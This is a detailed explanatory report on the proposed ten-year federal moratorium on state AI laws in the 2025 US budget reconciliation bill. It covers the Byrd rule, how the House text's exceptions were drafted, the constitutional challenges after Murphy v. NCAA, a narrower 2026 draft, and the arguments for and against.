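# The proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in the 2025 US budget reconciliation bill

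## How a ban on state AI laws came to be in a budget bill

On May 22, 2025, the US House of Representatives passed a large tax and spending bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. One clause would have barred states and cities for ten years from enforcing most laws that regulate artificial intelligence. Both supporters and critics called this clause the moratorium. Senate Republicans changed it from a mandatory ban into a condition on federal money (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

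### Preemption and the budget procedure

The moratorium relied on preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law under the Supremacy Clause of the Constitution. Preemption is express when the federal statute specifies which state laws it displaces. Otherwise, courts infer it from a conflict between the two laws or from signs that Congress meant to leave a whole field to federal law. *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (Frazier and Thierer, 2025), a guide by two supporters of the moratorium, classed the clause as express preemption because it explicitly barred states from enforcing certain laws.

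Congress preempts state law fairly often. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, for example, stopped states from regulating air carriers' rates, routes and services. The AI clause was unusual because it was so broad and because there were no federal AI rules to replace the state ones. Omer Tene, a privacy lawyer, told Bracy, an editor at the privacy professionals' association IAPP, that federal moratoriums are rare and have typically covered specific technologies already under federal regulation, such as commercial drones. Frazier and Thierer countered that Congress twice overrode state rules on telecommunications and the internet in the 1990s without replacing them. One of their examples, the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, fits their argument only loosely, because it barred just certain taxes on internet access and online commerce.

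An ordinary bill imposing the moratorium would have needed 60 votes in the Senate to end a filibuster, and Republicans held 53 seats. Reconciliation is the procedure Congress uses to bring taxes and spending into line with its budget plan. Senate rules limit debate on a reconciliation bill, so opponents cannot filibuster it and a simple majority can pass it. Using this procedure also made the moratorium harder to oppose, at least in principle, because a Republican who disliked it would have to get the clause removed or vote against the party's whole fiscal program.

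The Senate's Byrd rule restricts unrelated provisions in reconciliation bills. Senator Robert Byrd of West Virginia proposed it in the 1980s, after committees had begun adding many such provisions; he counted 122 extraneous items in a single bill. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Senate's Byrd Rule* (2025), the rule contains six definitions of extraneous matter. Two of them were relevant to the moratorium.

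Under one test, a provision is extraneous if it doesn't change outlays (money the Treasury pays out) or revenues. A change in the terms and conditions of federal spending can pass this test, but only if it affects how much money goes out. Under the other test, a provision is extraneous if its budget effects are "merely incidental" to its non-budgetary components. This second test has no dollar threshold. Gould (2024) studied how the Senate has applied it and found that budget effects are weighed against policy effects, all things considered, and that provisions with direct budget effects fare better than those with indirect ones.

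In 2015, the House voted to repeal the Affordable Care Act's individual mandate, which required most people to carry health insurance or pay a tax penalty. Repealing it along with the parallel mandate on employers would have saved about $147 billion over ten years, but the parliamentarian, the Senate official who advises on the rule, considered the savings incidental to a massive change in national policy. Senate Republicans then kept the mandate and cut the penalty to zero, which the parliamentarian accepted because the penalty was itself a budget item. A sponsor can therefore sometimes achieve nearly the same policy by changing taxes or spending. A ban on enforcing state laws that wasn't tied to federal money looked much more like the mandate than the penalty.

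The Byrd rule is enforced only if a senator raises a point of order against particular words in a bill. The presiding officer rules on the objection with the parliamentarian's advice, and if it succeeds, those words are removed and the rest of the bill goes on. Waiving the rule or overturning the presiding officer's ruling takes 60 votes, the threshold that reconciliation otherwise avoids. The Congressional Research Service's *The Budget Reconciliation Process* records that senators rejected 60 of 69 motions to waive the rule from 1985 to 2022. The rule does not bind the House, so its members could put the moratorium in their bill and leave the Senate to deal with any objection.

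### State AI law in spring 2025

Congress had passed no comprehensive AI statute by then. Members proposed more than 220 AI-related bills in 2024, but only four passed, according to The Markup's *Congress moves to cut off states' AI regulations*. States had passed more, with 99 AI-related laws in 2024 and 61 in 2025 through mid-May, according to *Congress' Plan to Break Up the Patchwork of State AI Laws* from MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation.

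Supporters of preemption were especially worried about two kinds of state law. Some bills would regulate the most advanced AI models directly. California's legislature passed one, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. New York was considering another, the RAISE Act, which would require yearly third-party audits of the largest developers. Other bills targeted discrimination by automated systems in areas such as hiring, lending and housing. Colorado enacted the broadest of these in 2024. When Governor Jared Polis signed it, he warned of a "complex compliance regime" and asked Congress for a national approach. Supporters of the moratorium repeatedly quoted his warning.

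They quoted the number of AI bills even more often. Frazier and Thierer (2025), in *1,000 AI Bills*, published two days before the moratorium's text appeared, wrote that legislators had introduced a thousand AI bills in just over four months, almost eight a day. The figure is about right as a count of all bills that concern AI. It includes some federal bills, though the great majority came from the states. It also includes many bills that would hardly burden AI companies, such as those that set up study committees, fund research or job training, govern how state agencies use AI, or make it a crime to distribute AI-generated child sexual abuse material. A few aimed to help the industry, including Montana's "right to compute" law, which protects the public's access to computing resources.

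Counts are much smaller under narrower definitions. *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025), a report for the Future of Privacy Forum, counted 210 bills in 42 states that could affect how private companies develop or use AI. It left out criminal statutes, task forces, workforce bills and passing mentions of AI. By October 2025, governors had signed eleven of those that directly affected the private sector, and nine more awaited a decision. The National Conference of State Legislatures defined private-sector bills more loosely and counted 589 for the year, according to IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session*.

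Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, went through the state AI bills while Congress was still debating the clause. He estimated in *Mythbusting the supposed "1,000+ AI state bills that would hobble innovation"* (2025) that roughly 40 percent were not really about AI, and that roughly 90 percent of the rest put no specific requirements on AI developers. Out of a thousand bills, that would leave about sixty. Adler doubted that more than forty or so proposed bills a year would matter to developers of the most advanced models, and he expected most of those to fail.

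The full-year totals show the same pattern. *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026), a memo for the Institute for Family Studies, uses MultiState's final count of 1,136 AI-related bills in 2025, of which 136 became law. Only 26 of those laws directly regulated AI companies, a little over 2 percent of the bills introduced.

People who favored lighter regulation came to accept much of this. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The AI Patchwork Emerges* (2026) called the vast majority of the 2025 bills harmless and the number of substantive ones relatively small. It argued that 2026 was different, because state legislatures were already considering several competing approaches to algorithmic pricing and AI transparency. The thousand bills were therefore poor evidence that a patchwork already existed in 2025, but somewhat better evidence of where state legislatures were heading. Even a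 few laws could be a heavy burden, since one strict law in California, where many of the leading developers are based, could shape how they build models for the whole country.

### The "learning period" and the industry's requests

The idea of a pause was about a year old when it reached the House bill. Tech Policy Press' *Why Both Sides Are Right and Wrong About a Moratorium* credits the idea to Adam Thierer, an analyst at the free-market R Street Institute who co-wrote the thousand-bills article. He proposed a "learning period moratorium" on new AI regulation in an R Street report in May 2024, and presented the idea to Congress's Joint Economic Committee in testimony the following month (Thierer, 2024).

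The idea of a moratorium came closer to legislation in early 2025, when a working group of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, chaired by Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, asked for comments on a federal privacy law and on how state AI laws might affect American leadership in AI. In a reply dated April 3, *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Thierer (2025) argued that Congress should ideally preempt state AI rules comprehensively. But the right scope for preemption was legally difficult and politically contentious, and Thierer doubted that Congress could agree on a federal framework to go with it, so he recommended a temporary moratorium instead.

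Thierer had proposed a pause on certain new regulations at the federal, state and local levels. The clause that the House passed would have restricted only the states and their local governments, leaving Congress and the federal agencies free to regulate. It would also have suspended enforcement of existing AI-specific state laws.

Companies were also asking for preemption during these months. In February 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argued against leaving AI regulation to the states, in a piece that Thierer's filing quotes. The firm said that large technology companies might cope with many sets of rules, but that startups lacked the resources and a patchwork of state laws would "cripple Little Tech". Larger companies also wanted a single federal law with light requirements.

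On May 8, three days before the House text came out, the Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing on AI competition with China. The witnesses were Sam Altman of OpenAI, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, Michael Intrator of the data center company CoreWeave and Brad Smith of Microsoft. In his opening remarks, the committee's chairman, Ted Cruz of Texas, praised the moratorium on internet taxes that Congress enacted in 1998 "so that state laws wouldn't balkanize and stymie the promise of e-commerce" (Lima-Strong, *Transcript*, 2025). He said the moratorium was for ten years, but the 1998 act set a three-year term, which Congress later extended. Cruz promised a bill that would, among other things, "prevent needless state overregulation". Later in the hearing, according to Frazier and Thierer, he asked the witnesses whether they might support a moratorium on AI regulation, and afterwards spoke of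 including a ten-year one in that bill.

Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming asked what a patchwork of burdensome state laws would do to the companies. "I think it would be quite bad," Altman replied, and said it was hard to imagine how OpenAI could comply with 50 different sets of regulation. He preferred one light-touch federal framework. He was asking for preemption together with a federal standard, whereas the moratorium would preempt state laws without setting one.

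### Eleven days in the House

Energy and Commerce published its part of the budget bill late on Sunday, May 11. The moratorium was subsection (c) of section 43201, under the heading "Artificial Intelligence and Information Technology Modernization". The same section gave the Commerce Department $500 million to modernize federal information technology, in part with commercial AI systems.

The most likely reason for this pairing is the Byrd rule. On its own, a ban on enforcing state laws neither spends nor raises money. Paired with an appropriation, it could be presented as part of a spending program. According to Frazier and Thierer, supporters answered the objection that the clause had no budget effect by pointing to the $500 million. Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America, an opponent of the ban, expected this argument and told The Markup that Republicans might call limits on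 state regulation essential to carrying out the spending.

The connection was weak because, under the House text, the department would have had the same $500 million to spend without the moratorium. A point of order can target a few words, so a senator could have challenged subsection (c) without affecting the appropriation. Supporters also argued that a uniform national market would speed up growth and so raise tax revenue, but such indirect effects count for little under the "merely incidental" test. Nextgov's first report on the text, *House budget bill would put 10-year pause on state AI regulation*, raised the Byrd rule problem. When Cruz rewrote the clause in June, he tied it to federal broadband money.

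The full committee began work on its text on Tuesday, May 13, and approved it the next day by 30 votes to 24, along party lines. The wording changed somewhat before the bill reached the floor. The main change was a new exemption for state laws that carry criminal penalties.

Democrats made one attempt to remove the clause. Luz Rivas of California drafted an amendment to strike it, but the Rules Committee decides which amendments the House may consider. Jim McGovern, the committee's senior Democrat, moved to allow a vote on the amendment. *Providing for Consideration of the Bill (H.R.1)* (2025), the committee's report of May 21, records that the motion failed 4 to 8, with every Democrat in favor and every voting Republican opposed. Those eight votes are weak evidence of the members' views on AI, because at the same meeting the majority rejected more than two dozen other Democratic motions,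 on subjects from Medicaid to the tax on gun silencers, by the same margin or nearly so.

The committee sent the bill to the floor under a closed rule, which allows no further amendments, so the full House never voted separately on the moratorium. The House passed the whole bill on May 22 by 215 to 214. IAPP noted in its report on the vote that taxes and spending had drawn far more attention than the AI clause.

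## What the House text would have stopped states from enforcing

The text that the U.S. House of Representatives passed would have barred states, cities, counties and other local governments from enforcing, for ten years, any of their laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems "entered into interstate commerce". The ten years would have started when the bill became law. President Trump signed the final bill on July 4, 2025, so the moratorium would have lasted until July 2035 if it had stayed in.

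The House text would have barred state agencies and attorneys general from enforcing any state AI law, new or existing, for ten years. Legislatures could still have passed AI laws during that time, and existing ones would have stayed on the books. The clause did not mention lawsuits by private citizens.

Many accounts of the moratorium rely on the committee draft of May 11, which differs from the text the House passed. The draft covered laws "regulating" AI, without the words "limiting, restricting, or otherwise". It did not mention interstate commerce, and it lacked the later exemption for criminal penalties. *Moratoria After Murphy*, Riggs's defense of Congress's power to pass such a ban, quotes the draft as the text the House passed. The changes mostly narrowed the clause, though the extra verbs gave companies slightly more grounds for challenging state laws.

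### What counted as AI

Subsection (d) defined four terms. It used a 2020 federal statute's definition of "artificial intelligence", which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet goals that people set. It defined an AI model as a software component that implements AI and computes outputs from inputs, and an AI system as any data system, hardware, tool or utility that runs on AI, even in part.

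The fourth term, automated decision system, was the broadest because it did not require AI. Statistical modeling or data analytics was enough if it produced a score, classification or recommendation that materially influenced or replaced a human decision, so an ordinary credit score would fit. Goodman (2025), in *House Moratorium on State AI Laws is Over-Broad, Unproductive, and Likely Unconstitutional*, thought the term would also cover a city's data-based rules for choosing which buildings to inspect first. Haykel (2025), in *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation*, a paper for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued that the definitions might reach social media feeds. That would have put at risk New York's and Utah's limits on addictive feeds for minors, which do not seem to have been a target of the moratorium.

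The phrase about interstate commerce probably excluded little from the moratorium, since companies sell most commercial AI products nationwide. It might have mattered for governments' own use of AI. New Hampshire forbids its agencies to use AI to manipulate, discriminate against or surveil the public, and Haykel thought this law was probably safe because it does not regulate AI in connection with interstate commerce. Goodman thought the moratorium would block a similar Texas bill, which required agencies to disclose their use of AI. Both could be right, depending on where the software comes from. A system that a state's own staff built and kept in-house has arguably never entered interstate commerce, while one bought from an out-of-state vendor has.

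### Three conditions and the word "and"

Paragraph (2) listed the laws that states could go on enforcing. Part (B) covered provisions with criminal penalties. Part (A) covered any law that met these conditions:

- (i) its "primary purpose and effect" is to remove legal obstacles to AI, to make AI easier to deploy or operate, or to streamline procedures such as licensing and zoning so that people adopt AI more easily;
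- (ii) it places no substantive requirement on AI, such as a rule on design, documentation or civil liability, unless federal law imposes the requirement or a generally applicable law imposes it in the same manner on non-AI systems with comparable functions; and
- (iii) it charges no fee or bond, unless the charge is reasonable and cost-based and comparable non-AI systems pay on the same terms.

Because of the "and" before (iii), a law would ordinarily have to meet all three conditions to be exempt. In their guide to the moratorium, Frazier and Thierer treated the conditions as separate exceptions, so meeting any one would be enough.

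A state attorney general might use a consumer protection statute against a company whose chatbot deceives customers. The statute meets (ii) because it treats all sellers alike and (iii) because it charges no fee, but it fails (i) because its purpose is unrelated to making AI easier to use. A civil rights law fails (i) for the same reason. Read literally, the exception would therefore protect neither law, though Frazier and Thierer's reading would protect both.

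But a law needs an exception only if the ban covers it. The state could argue that its consumer protection statute falls outside the ban because it regulates sellers, not AI. Frazier and Thierer add that courts often presume that Congress did not mean to displace states' traditional powers unless it made that purpose clear, though lawyers dispute whether this presumption applies to express preemption. The company could reply that an order to withdraw its chatbot "limits" an AI system, and that Congress would have had little reason to write an exception for generally applicable laws if the ban did not cover them.

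That last argument also counts against the literal reading. Hardly any general law has the promotion of AI as its main purpose, so if a law had to meet (i) as well, the words in (ii) about generally applicable laws would have almost no effect. Courts try to avoid readings that make part of a statute pointless. Treating all three conditions as separate exceptions would be worse, because (iii) alone would then exempt every law that charges no fee, including most of the AI laws that the moratorium's supporters wanted to stop. The most sensible reading is probably that a law had to meet either (i), or both (ii) and (iii), but a court would have had to rearrange the House's sentence to reach it.

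Even on this reading, a lot depended on two phrases that the bill left undefined. One was "generally applicable". In *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* (2025), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI found very little agreement among experts on what it means. According to Bullock, the only sure point is that such a law does not single out AI.

The other phrase was "comparable functions". Tech Policy Press' *Expert perspectives on 10-year moratorium on enforcement of US state AI laws* includes the objection that some abilities, such as making realistic deepfakes or driving a car, exist only because of AI. A general rule about such an ability would in practice apply only to AI, and it is unclear whether it would treat AI and other systems "in the same manner".

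Courts have had trouble with a similar test under the Internet Tax Freedom Act, which bars states from taxing online commerce differently from similar offline commerce. The Congressional Research Service's *The Internet Tax Freedom Act and Federal Preemption* (2021) describes two Illinois cases. In 2013 the state's supreme court found that website links that earn a commission on sales were no different from promotional codes in print and broadcast advertising, so Illinois could not impose a tax collection duty on the links alone. In 2019 an appeals court let Chicago tax streaming services differently from jukeboxes and pinball machines. It reasoned that people mostly stream at home or on their own devices, whereas businesses own the machines and the public uses them elsewhere.

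Privacy laws would have raised these problems early. Frazier and Thierer expected general privacy statutes to survive but thought that extra duties aimed only at AI might not. IAPP's *Policy analysis US House committee seeks moratorium on state AI rules* reached a similar conclusion about the committee draft, provided courts could separate the rules on automated decisions from the rest of each statute. Its conclusion was less certain for biometric data laws such as Illinois's. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research and advocacy group, told The Markup that it was reasonable to think California could keep enforcing its privacy law, but that states could not count on courts to agree.

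Frazier and Thierer advised states to write laws that do not single out AI. For example, a state could strengthen its anti-discrimination law for all automated decision-making systems that lenders use, rather than ban AI-driven discrimination in lending. The House text would probably have blocked such a law, because it also stopped states from regulating automated decision systems. To count as general, the law would have had to cover other kinds of systems too.

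### The exception for criminal penalties

Part (B) let states enforce any provision of a law "to the extent that the violation of such provision carries a criminal penalty". Such a provision did not have to meet any of the conditions in (A), because "or" joined the two parts.

The exception for criminal penalties applied to each provision separately, so a single statute could be partly enforceable. It set no minimum for how serious the crime had to be, so a state could have kept many of its AI rules enforceable by attaching a small criminal fine, for example by making it a misdemeanor for a developer to skip a required safety report. Although the measure was meant to lighten regulation, it would have given states a reason to add criminal penalties.

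### Five kinds of state law

The Colorado AI Act of 2024 requires developers of high-risk AI systems, and businesses that deploy them, to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. It also requires impact assessments and risk management policies. These are substantive requirements specific to AI, so the act clearly fails both (i) and (ii), and Haykel rated it likely to be void.

Colorado's act faced a legal challenge even without a moratorium. According to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it in April 2026. Two weeks later, the Justice Department joined the case against the state, and the state's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement. Three days later, a federal court blocked all enforcement. As of June 22, lawmakers had advanced a bill to replace the act with a narrower one, and the foundation expected Governor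 Polis to sign it.

The House text would also have stopped states from enforcing laws on the most advanced AI models, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which were enacted after the Senate vote, in September and December 2025. SB 53 requires large developers to disclose their safety policies, and Bullock thought a court would probably not call it generally applicable, because it applies specifically to AI companies. Its whistleblower protections had a better chance of remaining enforceable, since a state could argue that they regulate how companies treat their employees.

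Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 is much harder to classify. It protects people, especially musicians, against unauthorized imitation of their voices. Bullock notes that it applies to any technological means of reproducing a voice, but that Tennessee obviously passed it because of AI. Haykel thought the answer might depend on whether a court examined only the 2024 amendment, which looks like a response to AI, or the state's whole law on the commercial use of a person's name and likeness, which looks general. Tennessee could argue that the amendment only closed a loophole. Part (B) would also have protected the law to the extent that it makes such imitation a crime.

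Whether states could have enforced their deepfake laws would have depended on the type of penalty. Virginia's HB 2124, which Haykel lists as enacted in March 2025, makes it a crime to use synthetic content for fraud or defamation and lets the person depicted sue for damages. The criminal offense would have remained enforceable under the House text, but Haykel thought the right to sue might not have if the definitions covered the tools that produce such content. A deepfake law with only civil penalties would have had to rely on part (A) to remain enforceable.

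The word "and" matters most for general anti-discrimination statutes. The Illinois Human Rights Act bans discrimination in employment whatever tools the employer uses. If the three conditions were separate, the act would qualify under (ii). If a law had to meet all three, Illinois would have to show that the act does not regulate AI at all. The state would have a good argument, because the act imposes its duties on employers.

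In 2024, Illinois passed HB 3773, which amended the Illinois Human Rights Act to prohibit uses of AI that cause discrimination in employment and to require employers to tell workers when they use AI in employment decisions. The amendment took effect in January 2026. Haykel thought the moratorium would probably void it because it names AI. Illinois could still have pursued an employer for the same biased hiring under the older, general part of the act, but it could not have required the notice. Many workers would learn from that notice that an employer had used AI.

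### Whether Congress could pass such a ban

Both sides accepted that Congress can regulate AI in interstate commerce and override state laws that conflict with its rules. They disagreed about whether Congress could block state laws without making any rules of its own.

The main obstacle was *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), in which the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that prohibited states from authorizing sports betting. The Court relied on the anticommandeering doctrine, which it derives from the Tenth Amendment and which bars Congress from giving orders to state governments. According to Justia's summary of the case, the doctrine applies whether Congress orders a state to pass a law or forbids it to pass one. The betting provision was also not valid preemption, because it regulated no private actors.

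The moratorium was also phrased as an order to the states, but that alone would not have made it invalid. The Airline Deregulation Act is phrased the same way, and the Court in *Murphy* accepted it because in substance it gives airlines a federal right to operate without certain kinds of state regulation. The moratorium's validity therefore depended on whether it gave AI companies and users a similar right.

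Just Security's *AI Governance Needs Federalism, Not a Federally Imposed Moratorium* argued that the moratorium did not give private parties a federal right, as the Airline Deregulation Act had. The airline act was part of a comprehensive federal scheme for the industry, while no federal framework governed private AI development, and the moratorium's text did not purport to regulate private conduct. If forbidding states to act were enough to create a private right, the article argued, any order to the states would count as preemption, and the anticommandeering doctrine would mean nothing. Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, conceded that the clause did not order states to do anything, but thought that barring them from regulating without providing a federal substitute raised the same constitutional concern.

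Riggs answered that a right can exist without a regulatory scheme behind it, as First Amendment rights do. Courts also strike down state laws that burden interstate commerce too heavily, even when Congress has made no rules on the subject, as the Supreme Court did with an Illinois law on truck mudflaps. Riggs added that if Congress validly preempted state drug-labeling rules while imposing labeling duties of its own, and later repealed those duties, it would seem strange to say that the repeal turned the preemption into a command to the states. On this view, the moratorium would have given people a right not to be subject to a certain kind of state law.

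Riggs has the stronger argument, because the two bans differ in a way that answers the worry about empty rights. The betting law stopped states from lifting restrictions on private people, so it gave nobody any new freedom. The moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing restrictions, so companies would have been freer. A court can treat a ban like the moratorium as conferring a right without upholding one like the betting law. The House text was also easier to defend than the moratorium Riggs had in mind, because it suspended old and new laws alike. Riggs's version blocked only new laws, which would have left people in different states with different rights.

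The argument is weakest for laws about a state's own use of AI. If the moratorium had stopped New Hampshire from enforcing limits on its own agencies, it is hard to see how any private person would have gained a right.

The precedents are less conclusive than either side suggested. In *AI Federalism*, Bullock (2025) points out that the airline act also cut federal regulation of fares and routes, so Congress had previously blocked state rules in order to deregulate. But the act let states keep their laws on lost or damaged luggage, airport zoning and pilot licensing. Bullock found that preemption as broad as the moratorium had previously come only with extensive federal regulation, as with medical devices.

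The Internet Tax Freedom Act is closer in form to the moratorium. It too begins "No State or political subdivision thereof may", as the Multistate Tax Commission's *Internet Tax Freedom Act* (2023) shows, and Congress did not replace the state taxes with a federal one. Goodman objected to the comparison because the tax act covered a well-defined subject, internet sales were inherently interstate, and the act's first term was short. These are good reasons to doubt that the moratorium was wise, but they matter less to the commandeering question. The bar on commandeering is absolute, as Just Security stressed, and a valid preemption law does not become a command to the states just by covering more. The tax act is still weak support for the moratorium, because few courts have considered a Tenth Amendment challenge to it. The Congressional Research Service noted that such challenges might do better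 after *Murphy* and that scholars disagree about how far the decision reaches.

### The narrower draft of June 2026

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Two more members from each party joined them, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft would preempt only state and local laws that specifically target the development of AI models, and only for three years. States would keep laws of general applicability, common law remedies, and laws on the use or deployment of AI, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary*. These are separate categories, so the draft avoids the problem caused by the "and" joining the House bill's exceptions.

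The draft would also replace the state rules with federal ones. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and hire federally licensed auditors to check it. Developers would have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. Because these rules regulate private companies directly, the draft is much less open to the objection from *Murphy*.

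Even so, a House commission on AI dismissed it as no basis for "productive dialogue", the Washington Legal Foundation reported. Valerie Foushee, a Democratic co-chair of the commission, denounced any attempt to preempt the states.

The draft would let states keep enforcing most of the five kinds of law. Tennessee could protect voices, Virginia could punish deepfakes, and Illinois could enforce both its general ban on discrimination and its newer rules on AI in hiring. Colorado's original act would have kept its duties for businesses that use AI, though companies might have challenged its duties for developers. The main laws the draft would block are SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which overlap heavily with its own rules for developers.

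## The arguments for and against, and who made them

Supporters' main arguments for the moratorium were that differing state laws raise costs, especially for small firms; that a pause would give Congress time to write one national law; that state rules would slow the US in its competition with China; and that existing law already covers most of the harms that worry people. Representative Jay Obernolte, who later co-wrote the June 2026 draft, defended the clause in the House, and Governor Polis of Colorado was its best-known Democratic supporter. President Trump's advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios backed it, as did free-market groups such as the R Street Institute.

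OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz called for national AI standards, according to Insurance Journal's *Dozens of State Attorneys General Urge Congress Not to Block AI Laws*. The moratorium did not contain any such standards.

### The cost of differing state laws

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025), a national business lobby, and more than a hundred state and local chambers wrote to the Senate's leaders on June 9. They argued that small businesses lack the resources to deal with conflicting state rules. They also argued that one state's law affects customers in other states, because companies want to sell a single national product and will design it to satisfy the states that regulate.

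The moratorium's supporters had weak evidence about small firms. They cited a September 2024 US Chamber of Commerce report in which 25 percent of small business owners said they avoided AI tools because they were "concerned about legal or compliance issues". Most state AI laws, including Colorado's, had not yet taken effect, and the owners' concerns could just as well have been about copyright or customers' data.

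Frazier and Thierer argued that if New York passed the RAISE Act and Illinois passed a similar bill, developers would face two sets of reporting rules and outside audits, and smaller labs and startups would feel the cost most. But the RAISE Act was aimed at the largest developers, so it is a poor example of a burden on startups. The argument is stronger for laws like Colorado's, which also apply to businesses that merely use AI. Americans for Prosperity (2026), a free-market group, argued more broadly in a later coalition letter that large firms may be able to absorb the cost of vague and inconsistent state rules, but new competitors cannot.

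Six Democratic attorneys general replied in a June 23 letter that worries about a patchwork were overstated, because states regularly work together and build on each other's laws, according to Fox Rothschild's *Six State Attorney Generals Object to Proposed AI Enforcement Moratorium* (2025). State privacy laws give their argument some support. IAPP's *How proposed AI enforcement moratorium cuts into US state-level powers* quotes OpenAI lawyer Ben Rossen, who called the patchwork of those laws "not ideal" but "manageable", since they share many concepts. But he doubted that AI laws would line up as well, and thought that a patchwork of rules on the most advanced models would be "really damaging".

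States have so far done better at regulating those models than Rossen feared. New York revised the RAISE Act to bring it closer to California's SB 53. Two laws are limited evidence, though, and states have varied more in how they regulate other subjects, such as algorithmic pricing.

Many opponents of the moratorium accepted that a patchwork of state laws was a problem. Haykel, writing for a group that opposed the clause, agreed that preemption could spare startups high compliance costs and help American firms compete abroad. Representative Lori Trahan, who later worked with Obernolte, told a House hearing on May 21 that a patchwork was bad for business, innovation and consumers. They disagreed with supporters mainly over whether to block state laws before Congress had written anything to replace them.

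### Time for Congress

Polis had a practical reason to want a pause. Colorado's legislators had just failed to agree on changes to the AI act he had signed with misgivings, and a business-led attempt to delay the act by about a year had failed too. In KUNC's *As Colorado wrestles with how to regulate AI in business decisions* (2025), his spokeswoman said he supported preempting state law "for several years to give Congress time to figure this out". His office added that the pause would ideally be shorter than ten years.

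Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, opposed a "blanket and broad moratorium" in a letter to Congress (*Attorney General Phil Weiser letter to Congress RE*) and asked members to work on a federal framework instead. Both Weiser and Polis wanted Congress to act, but only Polis was willing to suspend state laws in the meantime.

Trahan argued that a moratorium would make Congress even less likely to legislate, according to Privacy Daily's *House Republican AI Moratorium Doesn't Block Consumer Protection Claims* (2025). The reasoning is that companies facing many state laws have a strong incentive to accept a federal one, but much less reason to bargain if Congress frees them from the state laws first. Some supporters of the moratorium did not think a federal law had to follow. The Chamber wrote in its letter that the pause would let Congress adopt rules "as necessary".

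At the same hearing, Sean Heather of the Chamber said Europe would never let its member states regulate AI individually. The comparison supports a national law better than it supports the moratorium, because the European Union adopted a common AI Act.

Supporters could answer Trahan that companies would again want a federal law as the moratorium neared its end. A shorter moratorium would preserve more of the pressure for a federal law, and *House Members Spar Over 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws* (Marx, 2025) reports that at least one House Republican was considering one. But Congress can extend a moratorium, as it did with the one in the Internet Tax Freedom Act, which it made permanent in 2016.

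Obernolte later said that people had misunderstood the clause. In February 2026 he told a telecommunications policy conference that it had begun as "a messaging amendment" and that its backers had never expected it to get out of committee, according to Route Fifty's *AI moratorium was never a 'long-term solution,' lawmaker says* (2026). He wanted Congress to "go first" and define what only the federal government may regulate, leaving states free to experiment with the rest. If his account is right, it may help explain why the House text had such a long term and loosely drafted exceptions, but the text the House passed was no narrower for it.

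### Competition with China

Sacks and Kratsios saw the moratorium as part of a wider policy of keeping the US ahead in AI. Digital Liberty's *Choosing America Over California in AI* records that Thierer made a similar case to Congress, urging it to set a national framework "to win the computational revolution". The argument is that every state rule takes money and engineers away from building models or delays their release. Chinese companies would have to follow the same rules when selling in those states, but not when competing with American firms elsewhere.

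Seventeen Republican governors (2025) opposed the moratorium in a letter of June 27, though they shared the goal of AI dominance. They called it "the next front in industrial competition" with China, but wrote that America "should not sacrifice the health, safety, and prosperity of its people" to win. The California Attorney General (2025) later questioned whether regulation and AI leadership conflict at all, pointing out that California regulates technology heavily and is home to 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies.

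That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, since most of those companies chose California before it had any rules on advanced AI. Developments after SB 53 took effect in January 2026 are better evidence. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, by November there were signs that AI was dramatically speeding up Anthropic's own AI development, and less striking signs of the same at OpenAI. Both companies are based in San Francisco, so California's law evidently did not stop its leading developers from moving fast. But SB 53 mainly requires disclosure, so their progress is little guide to what a stricter law would have done.

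### Whether existing law is enough

Frazier and Thierer argued that the moratorium would not leave AI unregulated, because laws on deceptive practices, civil rights, product defects and recalls would still apply to it. They quoted Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden: "There is no AI exemption from the laws on the books." They also quoted a 2024 advisory in which the Massachusetts attorney general told companies that the state's consumer protection, anti-discrimination and data security laws cover AI.

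The Massachusetts attorney general nevertheless joined a later letter against preempting state AI laws. The two positions are compatible because a general law can apply to AI and still miss some of the harm, as Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute told the May hearing.

In a letter to Congress, more than 140 civil rights and consumer groups argued that without transparency rules, state regulators would often be unable to see enough of an AI system "to even enforce laws of general applicability" (quoted in StateScoop's *Attorneys general urge Congress to reject ‘irresponsible’ state AI law moratorium*). Without the notice that Illinois requires, for example, few workers would know to complain about biased hiring software.

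Frazier and Thierer advise writing technology-neutral laws. That works for a ban on discrimination but is much less useful for a rule that people must be told when they are dealing with AI, because such a rule has to single out AI.

The groups weakened their case by overstating it. In their letter to the Senate, published by Demand Progress (2025), they called the clause a "total immunity provision" and said a company could deliberately design a harmful algorithm and be "unaccountable to lawmakers and the public". Federal law would still have applied to that company. State criminal penalties would also have applied under the House text, and most general state laws probably would have too, although the exception for them was badly drafted.

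### The opponents' different reasons

State officials were defending their own powers. The 40 attorneys general who wrote to Congress on May 16 called the clause "sweeping and wholly destructive of reasonable state efforts to prevent known harms". They objected that it offered no federal rules to replace the state ones, and noted that enforcing AI laws is mostly their job.

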